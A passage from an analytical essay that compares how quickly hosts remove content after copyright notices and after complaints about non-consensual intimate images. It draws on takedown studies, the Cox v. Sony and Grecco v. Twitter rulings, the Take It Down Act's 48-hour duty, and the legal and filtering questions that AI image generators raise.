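By this method, hosts removed only 4 per cent of the pages within 48 hours of the notice, and about 53 per cent were still up after 61 days. Google did better. It took a median of 11.4 days to drop a page from its search results, and it dropped 10.3 per cent within 48 hours. (These are the figures in the paper's results. The abstract has 11.7 days for the median, and the introduction has 11.7 per cent for the share dropped within 48 hours, which looks like a slip.)

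The researchers also used an AI model to sort the notices into commercial and non-commercial. Commercial notices mostly came from performers whose paid pictures had appeared elsewhere. Non-commercial notices concerned private pictures, often posted by a former partner or a blackmailer.

| | Commercial | Non-commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 1,514 | 50 |
| Web addresses | 67,019 | 3,483 |
| Gone from the host | 6.5% after 7 days, 47% after 61 days | 36% after 6 days, 61% after 50 days |
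| Gone from Google's results | 31% after 7 days, 97% after 50 days | 58% after 3 days, 87% after 7 days |

The 4 per cent figure is a fair measure of how long a picture stays up after a victim asks Google for help, but it doesn't reliably show how hosts respond to copyright notices. The notices in the archive had gone to Google, and the researchers had no record of whether anyone had also sent one to the hosts. Some hosts may never have heard from the victim. Others had probably already refused her request, because people often turn to Google after a site has ignored them. Sites that remove pictures promptly would be missing from the sample, since victims have no reason to write to Google about them.

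The later part of the host estimate is also uncertain. The researchers logged 5,535 removals by hosts, about 8 per cent of the addresses. The estimate of 47 per cent is much higher because they could observe each address for only part of the 61 days, and few addresses were old enough to provide data for the final weeks. Their program also counted a page as removed if it redirected visitors elsewhere, so some of the pictures counted as removed may only have moved.

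Missing notices aren't a problem in the Google figures, because Google certainly received these. Google and X are both subject to Section 512, yet Google's median removal time was more than 13 times X's average. Google also dropped most pages with private pictures within three days but needed weeks for most of the commercial ones, although both kinds of complaint were copyright notices. Perhaps its reviewers moved faster when a notice mentioned blackmail or an ex-boyfriend. That is a guess, since there were only 50 non-commercial notices, but the difference suggests that the legal label isn't the only thing that determines how quickly a company acts.

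Qiwei and colleagues also looked at the sites that drew the most complaints about private pictures. Thirteen ranked near the top by both number of notices and number of pages. Twelve of them were outside the country's 2,500 most visited sites, but each of the thirteen still drew between 1.6 million and 55 million visitors a month. Ten offered a way to request removal under the DMCA, but setting one up costs almost nothing, and nobody outside the site can tell whether anyone reads the requests.

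### Phishing sites and child abuse images

*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared how long different kinds of illegal website stay online, covering defamation, copyright, child abuse images and phishing sites, which imitate a bank's website to steal customers' passwords. Hosts generally removed the phishing sites within a couple of hours, according to *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image websites*, a post about the paper on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Sites with child abuse images lasted almost a month on average, but the median was 12 days, so a minority must have lasted far longer than the rest.

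Fake bank sites come down faster than child abuse images, even though the images are a more serious wrong, are illegal almost everywhere and are as easy for a host to recognise. No statute like Section 512 covers phishing, so copyright law does not explain the difference. Moore and Clayton attribute it to who was asking for removal. A bank loses money while a fake site is up, so it keeps pressing until somebody removes it. The Internet Watch Foundation, which kept the list of abuse sites, contacted only certain bodies directly and relied on other organisations, which had less reason to hurry, to pass on the rest of its reports.

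*Ethical Dilemmas in Take-down Research*, a later paper by the same researchers, concluded that a site's lifetime generally depended more on the incentives of the people trying to remove it than on its content or how it was hosted. It also found that motivation was not always enough. Companies that banks paid to remove phishing sites kept their lists secret from competitors, and sites missing from some of the lists stayed up.

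Removal of child abuse images seems to have become much faster since 2008. The average for the notices NCMEC sent in 2025 was 2.6 days, about a tenth of the 2008 figure. The two don't measure quite the same thing, because the 2008 figure counts websites and NCMEC's counts notices about particular items.

An average can also hide hosts that do nothing. Barker, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe one such host in *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Their organisation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, runs Project Arachnid, a set of tools that finds abuse images online and notifies the companies hosting them. Between 2018 and 2020 it detected 5.4 million images and sent notices to more than 760 companies. Nearly half of the images were on one file-hosting service run by Free, a French telecommunications company.

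Free mostly ignored the notices, and files often stayed up indefinitely. In 2021 the Centre published a report on this, and the international press covered it. Within days Free deleted every file that the Centre had reported and began allowing only its own internet customers to upload files.

The case counts against the recognition view, because a specialist organisation had told Free exactly which files to delete, so Free didn't have to find or judge them. It also counts against a simple version of the liability view, because the material was just as illegal before the press coverage. Free apparently did not expect anyone to enforce the law, but it could not avoid the damage from bad publicity.

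Services like Free's remain the main problem outside the large social networks. Barker and colleagues note that file hosts accounted for 93 per cent of the child abuse material the Internet Watch Foundation found in 2024. Ofcom opened investigations into seven file hosts in 2025.

### Counting from the upload

Every figure so far measures removal time from the moment somebody complains. A victim may care more about how long the picture was up in total, and copyright and harm-based removal compare very differently on that measure.

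Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms that remove something file a short record in a public database, including the date the user posted the item and the date the platform acted. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses about half a million of these records from 2024, all for items the platforms had labelled illegal. It excludes X because the platform's data looked suspicious.

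For each platform, the researchers fitted a curve in which the share of illegal items still up after t days is e^(−t/τ). Here τ is the average lifetime of an item, and half of the items are gone after about 0.7 × τ. The estimated τ was 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. The researchers call these estimates optimistic because the curve gives too little weight to items that stayed up for an unusually long time.

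Only YouTube and TikTok sorted their records well enough to compare types of material. The table gives the average lifetime in days for some types, and a dash means the platform had too few usable records.

| Type of illegal material | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violation | 276 | – |
| Privacy violation | 2,362 | 8 |
| Child endangerment | 88 | 1 |
| Defamation | 36 | 5 |
| Hate speech | 12 | 10 |
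| Intimate images without consent | – | 6 |
| Child sexual abuse material | – | 5 |

On YouTube, copyright violations stayed up 23 times as long as hate speech. Taken at face value, this table puts copyright removal among the slowest kinds.

Most of that delay probably comes before the complaint. If a record label finds a pirated song years after its upload, the database shows a delay of years even if YouTube deletes the video the same afternoon. The pattern is clearer still for privacy complaints, where an average lifetime of 2,362 days, about six and a half years, makes sense only if people complain about very old videos. YouTube's Content ID also blocks some copies as users upload them, so the formal removals probably include a large share of what the software missed.

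The platforms' own reports for 2024 support this reading. Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between receiving a notification and acting on it.

In the X experiment, the pictures reported for copyright infringement stayed up for 20 hours after the report. They were online for 17 to 20 days in total, because the researchers waited more than two weeks before reporting them.

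TikTok's average of six days to remove intimate images is encouraging, since it covers more than 12,000 items and the removals did not depend on copyright law. But like any average over removed items, it excludes those the platform left up.

### Why hours matter

To measure the effect of the delay, Truong and colleagues built a simulated social network of about 10,000 accounts joined by 1.8 million follower links, taken from real Twitter data. At each step an account can post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing. Accounts are more likely to reshare recent and popular posts. One post in a hundred is illegal, and at each step the platform has a fixed chance of deleting each illegal post.

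The researchers ran the simulation 70 times without removal and 70 times for each average delay they tested. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut the number of times users saw illegal posts by at least 95 per cent. When it was one day, removal cut that number by only about 60 per cent. Beyond 46 days, removal had practically no effect on how much illegal material was in circulation.

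The drop is so steep because most people who see a post in a feed see it early. Qiwei and colleagues cite research that information online reaches saturation within about 30 hours, and that popular Twitter hashtags lose attention after 17 hours. If removal takes nine hours on average, only 7 per cent of illegal posts are still up after a day. If it takes a day on average, 37 per cent are still up, and those posts have had time to reach most of their audience.

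The simulation overstates the effect of removal in one way, because deleting a post also deletes every reshared copy from every feed, whereas X left identical copies up. The simulation also gives illegal posts the same appeal as legal ones. If people share a fake nude of a classmate more eagerly than an ordinary post, a delay does more damage than the simulation predicts.

In another way, the model is too pessimistic about intimate images, because it covers only feeds, where old posts stop getting views on their own. A nude picture on a pornography site, under a woman's full name, can turn up years later when an employer or a new partner searches for her. Removal after 46 days is too late to stop the first wave of viewers, but it still protects her from those later searches.

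### Piracy reports on Telegram

Section 512 was written for films and television, so copyright removal ought to work best on pirated films. Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested this on Telegram in *Binge, Bot, Repeat*. Telegram is a messaging service with more than a billion users, where anyone can open a public channel and post files to its subscribers.

Between February and April 2026 the researchers used an AI classifier to find new piracy channels. It identified 802, half of them less than about four days old, and these led to another 299 connected channels, most of them older and larger. The researchers reported all 1,101 channels to Telegram. They also sent details of 14,742 posts to the 17 American production companies whose films and programmes appeared in them.

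Two weeks after each report, 524 of the channels, or 47.6 per cent, were gone. Telegram confirmed that it had removed 309. The researchers think it unlikely that the owners closed the other 215 themselves, because piracy channels rarely disappear on their own. In some of the surviving channels, Telegram replaced individual posts with copyright notices, at least 15,000 posts in total.

The researchers had no comparison group of similar channels that nobody reported, so they can't be sure how many would have disappeared anyway. Their messages were also not quite copyright notices, since the researchers did not own the films and wrote to Telegram's general abuse address. Some of the production companies then pursued the matter themselves, and nine said the reports had contributed to their own takedown efforts.

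Even so, removing half the channels in two weeks is much slower and less complete than X's removal of every picture in 25 hours. The owner of a removed channel also loses little, because many channels advertise a backup in advance and ask subscribers to join it in case the main one disappears.

Of the seven companies that received the reports, four valued the explanations that came with each one, such as what kind of post it was and where its links led, and three wanted only the web address. Telegram later removed a median of 31.4 per cent of the reported posts for companies in the first group and 12.7 per cent for companies in the second. Seven companies are too few to prove much, and the first group may simply have more active anti-piracy teams. That would fit Moore and Clayton's rule, since a more determined complainant gets more removed.

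### Where copyright notices are faster

Copyright notices had a decisive advantage over nudity complaints on X in 2024. X was subject to American courts and handled copyright notices every day, while it risked nothing by ignoring complaints about nudity. Other large American hosts were in much the same legal position before the Take It Down Act, but none of these studies ran the same comparison on them. TikTok's figures suggest that some platforms removed intimate images reasonably quickly without any copyright claim.

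Copyright removal's speed advantage fades on hosts that don't fear an American lawsuit. A small pornography site earns its income from the pictures, and the victim has neither the money nor the registered copyright to make a credible threat to sue. Telegram is in between, since it acts on many reports from large film companies but lets the channels come back.

Other kinds of complaint can lead to removal as quickly as copyright complaints, or faster. Fake bank sites were taken down within hours in 2008. Germany and Austria used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal material within 24 hours, and platforms reported in 2022 that they had removed 80 per cent of illegal content there within that time. This self-reported figure is close to what X achieved with copyright, and it covers material that is often harder to judge than a pirated film. Such deadlines risk over-removal, and France's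 Constitutional Council struck down a similar law in 2020 over concerns about free expression.

Moore and Clayton's rule about determined complainants explains the banks' results well, but not X's response. The invented women sent one report for each picture and never followed up, yet X deleted every picture in the copyright group. This is probably because X had built its copyright process for film studios, which do follow up, and treated everyone who used the form the same way. The nudity form had no such powerful users, so the outcome of a victim's report depended on how hard she could press it herself.

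Google's record suggests that liability alone doesn't make removal fast. It faced the same law as X but took 11 days where X took one. Yet within 61 days it had dropped an estimated 99.96 per cent of the pages people reported. The threat of a copyright suit therefore seems to make it nearly certain that a large company will act, but it doesn't determine how soon, and neither does the expected-cost calculation. In the cases where removal reliably took hours, either somebody was losing money by the hour, as the banks were, or the law set a deadline in hours.

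## Two changes in the law that test the liability explanation

To learn whether fear of lawsuits makes hosts remove content quickly, researchers have had to compare different hosts, or two kinds of complaint on the same host. Such comparisons always mix the effect of the law with other differences. For example, X's copyright form asked for different information from its nudity form. In 2026 the law itself changed twice. On 25 March the Supreme Court made it much harder to hold a company liable for its users' copyright infringement, and on 19 May the federal duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours took effect.

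Social scientists call this a natural experiment. An event outside their control changes conditions for one group but not another, and they compare the two groups much as they would in a trial. This one looks promising because the two changes push in opposite directions. A network that buys better software or hires more moderators should get faster at both kinds of complaint, but it is hard to think of an ordinary business reason to slow down on copyright and speed up on NCII in the same spring.

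### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation of fast removal | Copyright removal after 25 March | NCII removal after 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts fear liability | Slower or less complete, above all at companies that now have the least to fear | Faster, but only at companies that the FTC can reach |
| Software recognises the file | No change | Faster only for copies of pictures already on a list |
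| Nobody checks the complaint | Fewer wrongful removals, because hosts can afford to ask questions | Faster, with more wrongful removals |
| A determined complainant keeps pressing | No change, because film studios and record companies still press | Little change unless somebody presses on the victim's behalf |

Liability should also affect when hosts remove content. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a picture, so they have no legal reason to do it at hour 5 rather than hour 47. Section 512 only requires hosts to act "expeditiously", so every extra hour adds a little legal risk. If hosts respond mainly to the law, many NCII removals should fall shortly before the 48-hour deadline, and copyright removals should show no such cluster.

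People who think removal always comes too late predict that many viewers will see a post before it comes down. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, an average delay of one day cut views of illegal posts by only about 60 per cent. A network that always took the full 48 hours the law allows would prevent fewer views than that.

Platforms had a year to prepare for the Act, and the Supreme Court had agreed in June 2025 to hear the copyright case. Careful companies could have adjusted months ahead, so comparing April with June 2026 would probably understate the effects of both changes. The X experiment of 2024 is a better starting point because it came before both.

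### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access. Sony and other record companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to look for people sharing pirated music. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). Each notice gave a Cox subscriber's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

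Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests to stop. Ochoa (2026) reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the company closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement in those two years, about one for every 5,100 notices. In the same period it cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. A federal appeals court ruled in an earlier case that Cox had not reasonably carried out a repeat-infringer policy and so had no safe harbor. A jury then awarded the record companies just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion.

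All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion. For decades lower courts had held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Thomas replaced knowledge with intent. A provider is now liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, and a copyright owner can prove that in two ways:

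- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it marketed its software to people who had used Napster for pirated music.
- **Tailoring.** The provider offered a service with no substantial lawful use.

Internet access has countless lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged piracy, however feebly, so the record companies could prove neither.

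They had also argued that the safe harbor would be pointless if providers were not otherwise liable. Thomas answered that Section 512 only adds defences. Under the statute, a provider that does not qualify for the safe harbor can still argue that it did not infringe.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". A provider that doesn't fear liability doesn't need the protection, so it has no reason to meet the conditions. This is the liability view, and it implies that providers will stop meeting them.

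### Why a host may still fear a notice

Some lawyers think the forecast applies to every kind of provider. Five days after the ruling, the Mass Law Blog concluded that a company can ignore takedown notices without incurring contributory liability as long as it doesn't promote infringement. Corwin (2026) calls the result a "nullification" of the safe harbor. But in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, Bercu (2026) disputes the reading of the head of the Copyright Office and argues that the decision "did not gut copyright law".

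Much of the quarrel depends on how closely a social network resembles Cox. A notice to Cox reports something that has already happened. Cox has no file to delete, so the takedown procedure never applied to it. It also could not tell who was responsible. Sotomayor gave the example of a family home where the culprit might be a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A notice to a social network identifies one file, still on the network's servers, and the account that posted it. If the network does nothing, it keeps showing a picture that it has specific reason to think is unlawful.

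Thomas doesn't distinguish between the two in his opinion. Cotropia and Gibson expect hosts to argue that they had no intent to infringe even after a specific notice, and Ochoa accepts that the ruling, read literally, supports that argument.

Contributory infringement depends on intent, but Ochoa points to two other claims that don't. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement that it could have stopped. Cox avoided this claim because its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, but a network that sells advertising beside a pirated video may find it harder to avoid. A host can also infringe directly. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, a company that shows a picture stored on its own servers may itself be displaying the work. The safe harbor protects a host from all of these claims, so Ochoa expects hosts to keep their takedown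 procedures.

Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) gave hosts similar advice. The law professor Justin Hughes called vicarious liability "a sticky wicket" for them. Another lawyer thought reputable marketplaces would keep acting on notices anyway, partly because no large platform wants a reputation as a pirate site.

Search engines face less liability risk, since they mostly link to pages on other people's servers. Cotropia and Gibson think that a search engine that knowingly links to infringing material may now be in much the same position as Cox. The liability view therefore leads to a more specific prediction than Sotomayor's, that Google's takedowns should slow more than X's. The 2024 measurements by Qiwei and colleagues provide a baseline for Google too.

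The earlier worked example suggests that little should change for hosts. In that example, ignoring a notice earned the host $1 and had an expected cost of $100. Ochoa infers from *Cox* that knowing about someone else's infringement will no longer make a contributory infringer's conduct wilful. If courts applied that to hosts generally, the award might fall to the non-wilful median of $3,000 and the expected cost to $30. The host would still gain by leaving the photograph up only if its chance of paying fell below 1 in 3,000.

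### Grecco v. Twitter

Six days later, on 31 March, a federal court in California became the first to apply *Cox* to a social network, and it refused to dismiss the case. The photographer Michael Grecco's company had sued X under its old name, Twitter, alleging that it sent takedown emails about 111 copyrighted works and that X did nothing. Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, and nobody has yet proved them.

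In a footnote, the judge held that the case differed from *Cox* because Grecco had given notice of specific works, X "took no action to remove the infringing materials", and Grecco had alleged that the infringement was wilful. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) takes this to mean that *Cox* protects a company with some compliance programme but not one that ignores specific notices altogether.

Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, is unconvinced. He suspects that the judge had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled and added the footnote to avoid rewriting it. He also objects that the record companies sent Cox many notices and that Cox did nothing either. That slightly overstates Cox's inaction, since it did send warnings and close 32 accounts, but it closed only one account for every 5,100 notices.

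The ruling on direct infringement may matter more, because *Cox* doesn't apply to it. Courts normally require a deliberate act by the company itself for direct infringement, and a user had posted each picture. The judge reasoned that once X had the notices, leaving the pictures up was its own decision and amounted to "active display". Goldman thinks higher courts could reverse this and every other part of the ruling. In June another federal court in California rejected a similar argument against YouTube.

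If the judge's reasoning survives, a host that ignores a proper notice is almost certain to face a serious claim, with or without *Cox*, so the content of the notice would matter a good deal. Grecco's company also sued TikTok over 22 photographs, and in March 2025 a different judge found that complaint too vague because it didn't say when the notices were sent or how they identified the pictures. The complaint against X gave the dates, the works and their registrations.

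The sums are still large enough to matter to a host. The judge ruled that Grecco had sued too late over 38 of the 111 works. If he qualified for statutory damages on all of the remaining 73, X would owe between $54,750 and about $11 million.

The case is also a reason for caution about the X experiment. If Grecco's allegations are true, X, which promptly deleted the pictures of invented women, left more than a hundred professional photographs up after repeated notices from an owner who was plainly willing to sue. Liability alone would not easily explain that, and neither would the idea that determined complainants get results.

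### Copyright removal since the ruling

No published study appears to have measured how fast hosts act on copyright notices since March, but indirect signs point to little change. On 1 December, eight months after *Cox*, Trendacosta still described it as "trivially easy" to use copyright to censor critical speech. She campaigns against such censorship and gives no timings, but a collapse in copyright removal would have been good news for her side, and she reports none.

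Copyright owners have meanwhile turned to Congress. According to PYMNTS, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Thom Tillis are drafting a joint bill that would make internet providers block foreign piracy sites when a court orders it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also investigate whether providers are abandoning Section 512 and, if so, make some of its requirements compulsory. A host that expects a stricter law may decide not to dismantle its copyright department.

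A lack of visible change is weak evidence against the liability explanation, because *Cox* left other claims available and the safe harbor is an inexpensive way to guard against them. The Take It Down Act is a better test of that explanation.

### The 48-hour duty

Section 3 of the Act applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post, and to those that regularly publish NCII. According to the FTC (2026), covered platforms include social media, messaging, and image- or video-sharing sites. Each platform must offer a conspicuous way to request removal and explain it in plain language.

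A valid request needs a signature, the picture's location, contact details and a brief statement that the person did not consent, while a copyright notice needs six items. The duty extends to "known identical copies", but it is debatable whether that includes recompressed or cropped ones. A cautious platform would use perceptual hashes and remove near matches too, since the Act bars claims against it for removing material in good faith.

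Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation. Only the FTC can seek it, and the Act gives the person in the picture no right to sue the platform. Whether the penalty deters a platform therefore depends on how it expects the FTC to enforce the Act.

A rough calculation shows how much the threat of a penalty could matter. Suppose a picture earns a host $1 if it stays up and checking a request costs $5 in staff time, so the host is $6 better off ignoring it. If the FTC imposes the full penalty for each ignored request, the host does better to comply once the chance of a penalty exceeds about 1 in 8,800. In the earlier example, set before the Act, the chance of paying anything was 1 in a million because Section 230 blocked nearly every suit.

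One in 8,800 is a low bar for a large American company. The FTC could also bring a single case over many ignored requests, and the penalties for 1,000 of them would come to $53 million. The bar is much harder to reach for an anonymous site abroad, because the FTC would first have to find the owner.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

On the day the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that have ignored a valid request or have no process for making one. The agency has advised platforms to give each request a reference number and update the sender on its progress.

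In May it also sent warning letters to 12 websites that offer to undress people in photographs, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. In its template letter, the FTC tells each site to contact the agency within 48 hours to discuss how it will comply. The FTC also cites a 2018 case in which it alleged that publishing people's intimate images without consent broke the general consumer protection law it enforces. The FTC could therefore already act against some publishers of these images, but it had no removal deadline to enforce against platforms.

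The choice of targets is a little surprising. A nudification site makes pictures for its customers and may not host user posts, so it is unclear whether it counts as a platform under the Act. Other hosts would have learned more about their own risk from a letter to a social network that had ignored a victim.

As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against any platform for missing the deadline. In October, however, the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a business that sold help to victims of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate pictures unless the victim pays. The agency alleged that the firm misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks. That case concerns false promises to victims and puts no pressure on hosts. The agency has also been explaining the law to the public, including in a December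 session for librarians called *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

The threat may still be real after six months without a case, because an investigation can take longer than that and platforms may be complying. But a host that judges by the FTC's actions rather than its announcements has had little reason so far to raise its estimate of the risk.

### Reporting forms at the deadline

Between February and May 2026, researchers for the Berkman Klein Center went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search as a victim would. They recorded the wording, the categories and the messages that followed a report. They did not measure removal times, and most of their work came before the duty took effect, so their paper can show how ready the platforms were but not whether they complied.

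Some platforms had clearly responded to the law. Reddit listed "US Take It Down Act" among its main reporting categories, and X offered a report of that name inside a broader form on safety and sensitive content. In the 2024 experiment, X had offered only its own nudity policy. Better software wouldn't explain why the companies named the statute in their menus, so this is decent evidence that the law changed at least the forms.

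On other platforms, victims had to guess which category to choose. Facebook and Instagram placed these reports under "Bullying, harassment or abuse" or "Adult content", and TikTok placed them under violence or sexual content. Snapchat asked people to report the same picture twice, once in the app and once through a web form. All seven platforms let people report without an account, though Reddit, Google and Snapchat encouraged them to sign in or supply a username. X listed no organisation that could help victims.

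No platform gave a clear timetable for a decision, although the Act was about to impose one. X promised to notify people after "a few days". On both TikTok and X, a reported picture disappeared from the reporter's own feed but stayed visible to everyone else, so a woman who checked might reasonably think it had been removed.

The platforms also differed on how much proof of non-consent they required. Meta's written rules accept a report from the person in the picture as sufficient if the picture is not commercial. Google requires several conditions to be met, including that the person isn't being paid for the picture anywhere. Meta's approach is close to the copyright form, on which the claimant's own statement is provisionally accepted, and it suits a 48-hour limit much better than Google's does. The Center recommends that platforms go further by removing the picture as soon as the person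 reports it and checking afterwards, with a proper appeal for the uploader.

Earlier evidence suggests that the platforms had much to improve. The Center cites a 2022 study by the British domestic abuse charity Refuge, in which more than half of the people who reported intimate images heard nothing back. About 41 per cent had reported material more than three times to get a reply.

Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues interviewed survivors about such experiences for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, a paper they presented in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The survivors wanted more human involvement in sensitive decisions. A short deadline could work against this, because the cheapest way to answer every request in 48 hours is to let software decide. A platform could then comply fully with the law while giving victims even less human contact. The interviews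 also show that the platform controls the evidence. Removing a picture within hours helps the victim, but she may need a record of it for the police, and the Act's deadline doesn't ensure that one is kept.

### The British deadline

The British government announced the same limit in February 2026 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Ofcom, the regulator, already had many of the powers needed to enforce it. It supervises platforms under the Online Safety Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

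If Ofcom can use the same fines to enforce the new deadline, Britain's penalties look heavier than America's. A company with revenue of $3 billion would risk a fine of up to $300 million, and the FTC would have to prove more than 5,600 violations to reach that sum. Ofcom has also told some services to use hash matching for intimate images, so Britain is pushing companies to recognise these images while also increasing their liability. If removal gets faster there, it will be harder to tell which of the two caused it.

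Britain could serve as a comparison for the copyright change, because *Cox* did not affect British law. If American liability matters, platforms should become less likely to act on notices about infringement in the United States, but not on notices about infringement in Britain. Most large platforms probably run one copyright system for both countries, though, and would have to keep it at the British standard. The effect of *Cox* should therefore be easiest to see at companies that do business only in the United States.

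### How researchers could settle it

Researchers should repeat the X experiment, but file both kinds of report at the same time and use more than five invented women per group, because X seems to decide woman by woman. If X now complies with 80 per cent of valid requests, there is still a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that it would remove all the pictures of five women, and the study could easily mistake patchy compliance for full compliance. With 20 women, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. The researchers would also have to check each picture from several accounts, since X may hide it only from the person who reported it.

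| Result of a repeat | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Copyright slower, NCII faster | Strong support for the liability view |
| Copyright unchanged, NCII removed within 48 hours | Support for the liability view, if sites beyond the FTC's reach have not changed |
| Both faster | Better software or more staff |
| Both unchanged | Liability matters less than its supporters think, or X doesn't expect the FTC to act |

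The Act protects an identifiable individual, and an AI-generated woman who resembles nobody isn't one. X could refuse to remove her picture without breaking the law, so a refusal would be weak evidence about its compliance. Using real volunteers doesn't solve the problem, because a volunteer who agrees to the posting can't honestly state that she did not consent.

Records of real cases would avoid this. Organisations such as the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative and the Revenge Porn Helpline already help victims send requests. With the victims' permission, they could record when each request went out and check every few hours whether the picture was still up. The reference numbers the FTC recommends would make it easy to match requests to outcomes. People who seek help from a charity may have harder cases than most, but that bias would be about the same from month to month.

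X is also a poor site to study alone. The Grok scandal broke there a few months before the duty took effect and led to a European investigation, so X had reasons to improve that were unrelated to the Take It Down Act. A study should include hosts that had no such scandal, and a kind of complaint that neither legal change affects, such as defamation.

Platforms could publish their removal times for NCII, but the Act doesn't require them to include these images in their transparency reports. The FTC is better placed to ask for the data. Removal times for individual requests, unlike an average, would show whether removals cluster before hour 48.

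For copyright, researchers could follow web addresses from the Lumen archive, as Qiwei and colleagues did in 2024, and compare Google's removal times before and after *Cox*. They could also check the Copyright Office's public directory of agents for lapsed entries. A host has to renew its entry every three years to keep the safe harbor, and renewing costs almost nothing. If hosts come to believe that they no longer need the protection, some will stop renewing.

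## Whether notices and matching can work for AI outputs

Section 512 and the Take It Down Act both rely on somebody identifying an existing file, but an image generator makes new pictures. How much the older methods can help depends on whether a company is refusing to make a picture, removing one that a user has posted, or trying to stop one from coming back after a complaint.

### Fakes that somebody has posted

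A takedown notice works as well for a fake image on a social network as for a real photograph. A woman whose former boyfriend turned her holiday snapshot into a nude can request its removal under the Take It Down Act. The host doesn't have to work out whether the picture is real, because the Act covers both real and fake images.

A woman's objection may be even more credible when the image is a fake than when it is a real photograph. Many people publish nude photographs of themselves, but far fewer ask for realistic nude fakes, so a woman who objects to one is very probably telling the truth.

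### Whether the Take It Down Act covers the generator

She may also want to complain to the company whose generator made the picture. That company has a removal duty only if it runs a "covered platform", meaning a public service that is mainly a forum for users' material or that regularly publishes, hosts or makes available NCII.

A generator that returns each picture privately to the customer who asked for it is not a forum. If only a few customers misuse it, nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) is hardly its regular business either.

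Social features can affect whether notices and matching work for an AI service. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*, a law firm's guide, advises AI companies to check whether users can store or share intimate pictures on their service, for example in a public gallery. Even a text chatbot could host such pictures if it lets customers upload documents.

In letters sent in May, the FTC warned nudification sites that it had "reason to believe" they were covered platforms and objected that they gave people no way to request removal. It made no formal findings in the letters and didn't explain which part of the definition the sites met. Presumably it reads the definition broadly, so that a site "makes available" NCII when it gives a fake to the customer who ordered it. If a court agreed, a general image generator that did this often enough might be covered too.

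The letters the agency sent before the deadline offer little guidance on that point. It wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Several of them run large AI generators, but they also host users' posts or files, and none of the 15 is known mainly for its AI models.

Coverage might help the woman less than she hopes. Her request has to identify where the picture is, and she has probably seen only the copy on the social network. Even if the AI company found and deleted the copy in her former boyfriend's account, he would still have the one he downloaded. The Act also doesn't require anyone to stop generating pictures.

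### Section 230 and a company's own output

If she sues the AI company instead, it may try to rely on Section 230, which doesn't protect a company for material it helped to create. The holiday snapshot showed a clothed woman and the model drew the naked body, so the company looks at least partly responsible for the image. At the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch similarly suggested that an AI that writes poetry goes beyond choosing and arranging other people's material, but his remark wasn't a ruling.

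The company could answer that the user supplied the photograph and the request, and that its model is only a tool, like photo-editing software. Courts have often asked whether a website materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. A man who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a lie about his neighbour is still the source of the lie, whereas the model is the source if he asks who his neighbour is and it invents a criminal conviction. The fake nude is closer to the invented conviction, although the user did ask for it.

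Even without Section 230 protection, a company is liable only if the plaintiff proves a legal wrong. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 and won in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer.

It is just as doubtful that the copyright safe harbor protects an AI generator, because Section 512(c) covers material that a service stores for its users. A film studio can therefore argue that an AI company cannot avoid liability by following a takedown procedure and should have prevented the infringing picture.

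### Filters at the moment of generation

To stop its AI system from producing a prohibited picture, a company can check the typed request, any photograph the user uploads and the finished output. Hash matching is little use for the output because a new picture isn't on any list of known images, so the filter has to assess what the picture resembles.

One common way to match pictures uses a neural network to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar numbers. Software then measures how close a new picture is to reference pictures of, say, Mickey Mouse. Perceptual hashing compares patterns of light and dark, so it would miss Mickey in a new pose. The neural network method would probably flag that picture, but it might also flag a lawful parody or somebody else's cartoon mouse.

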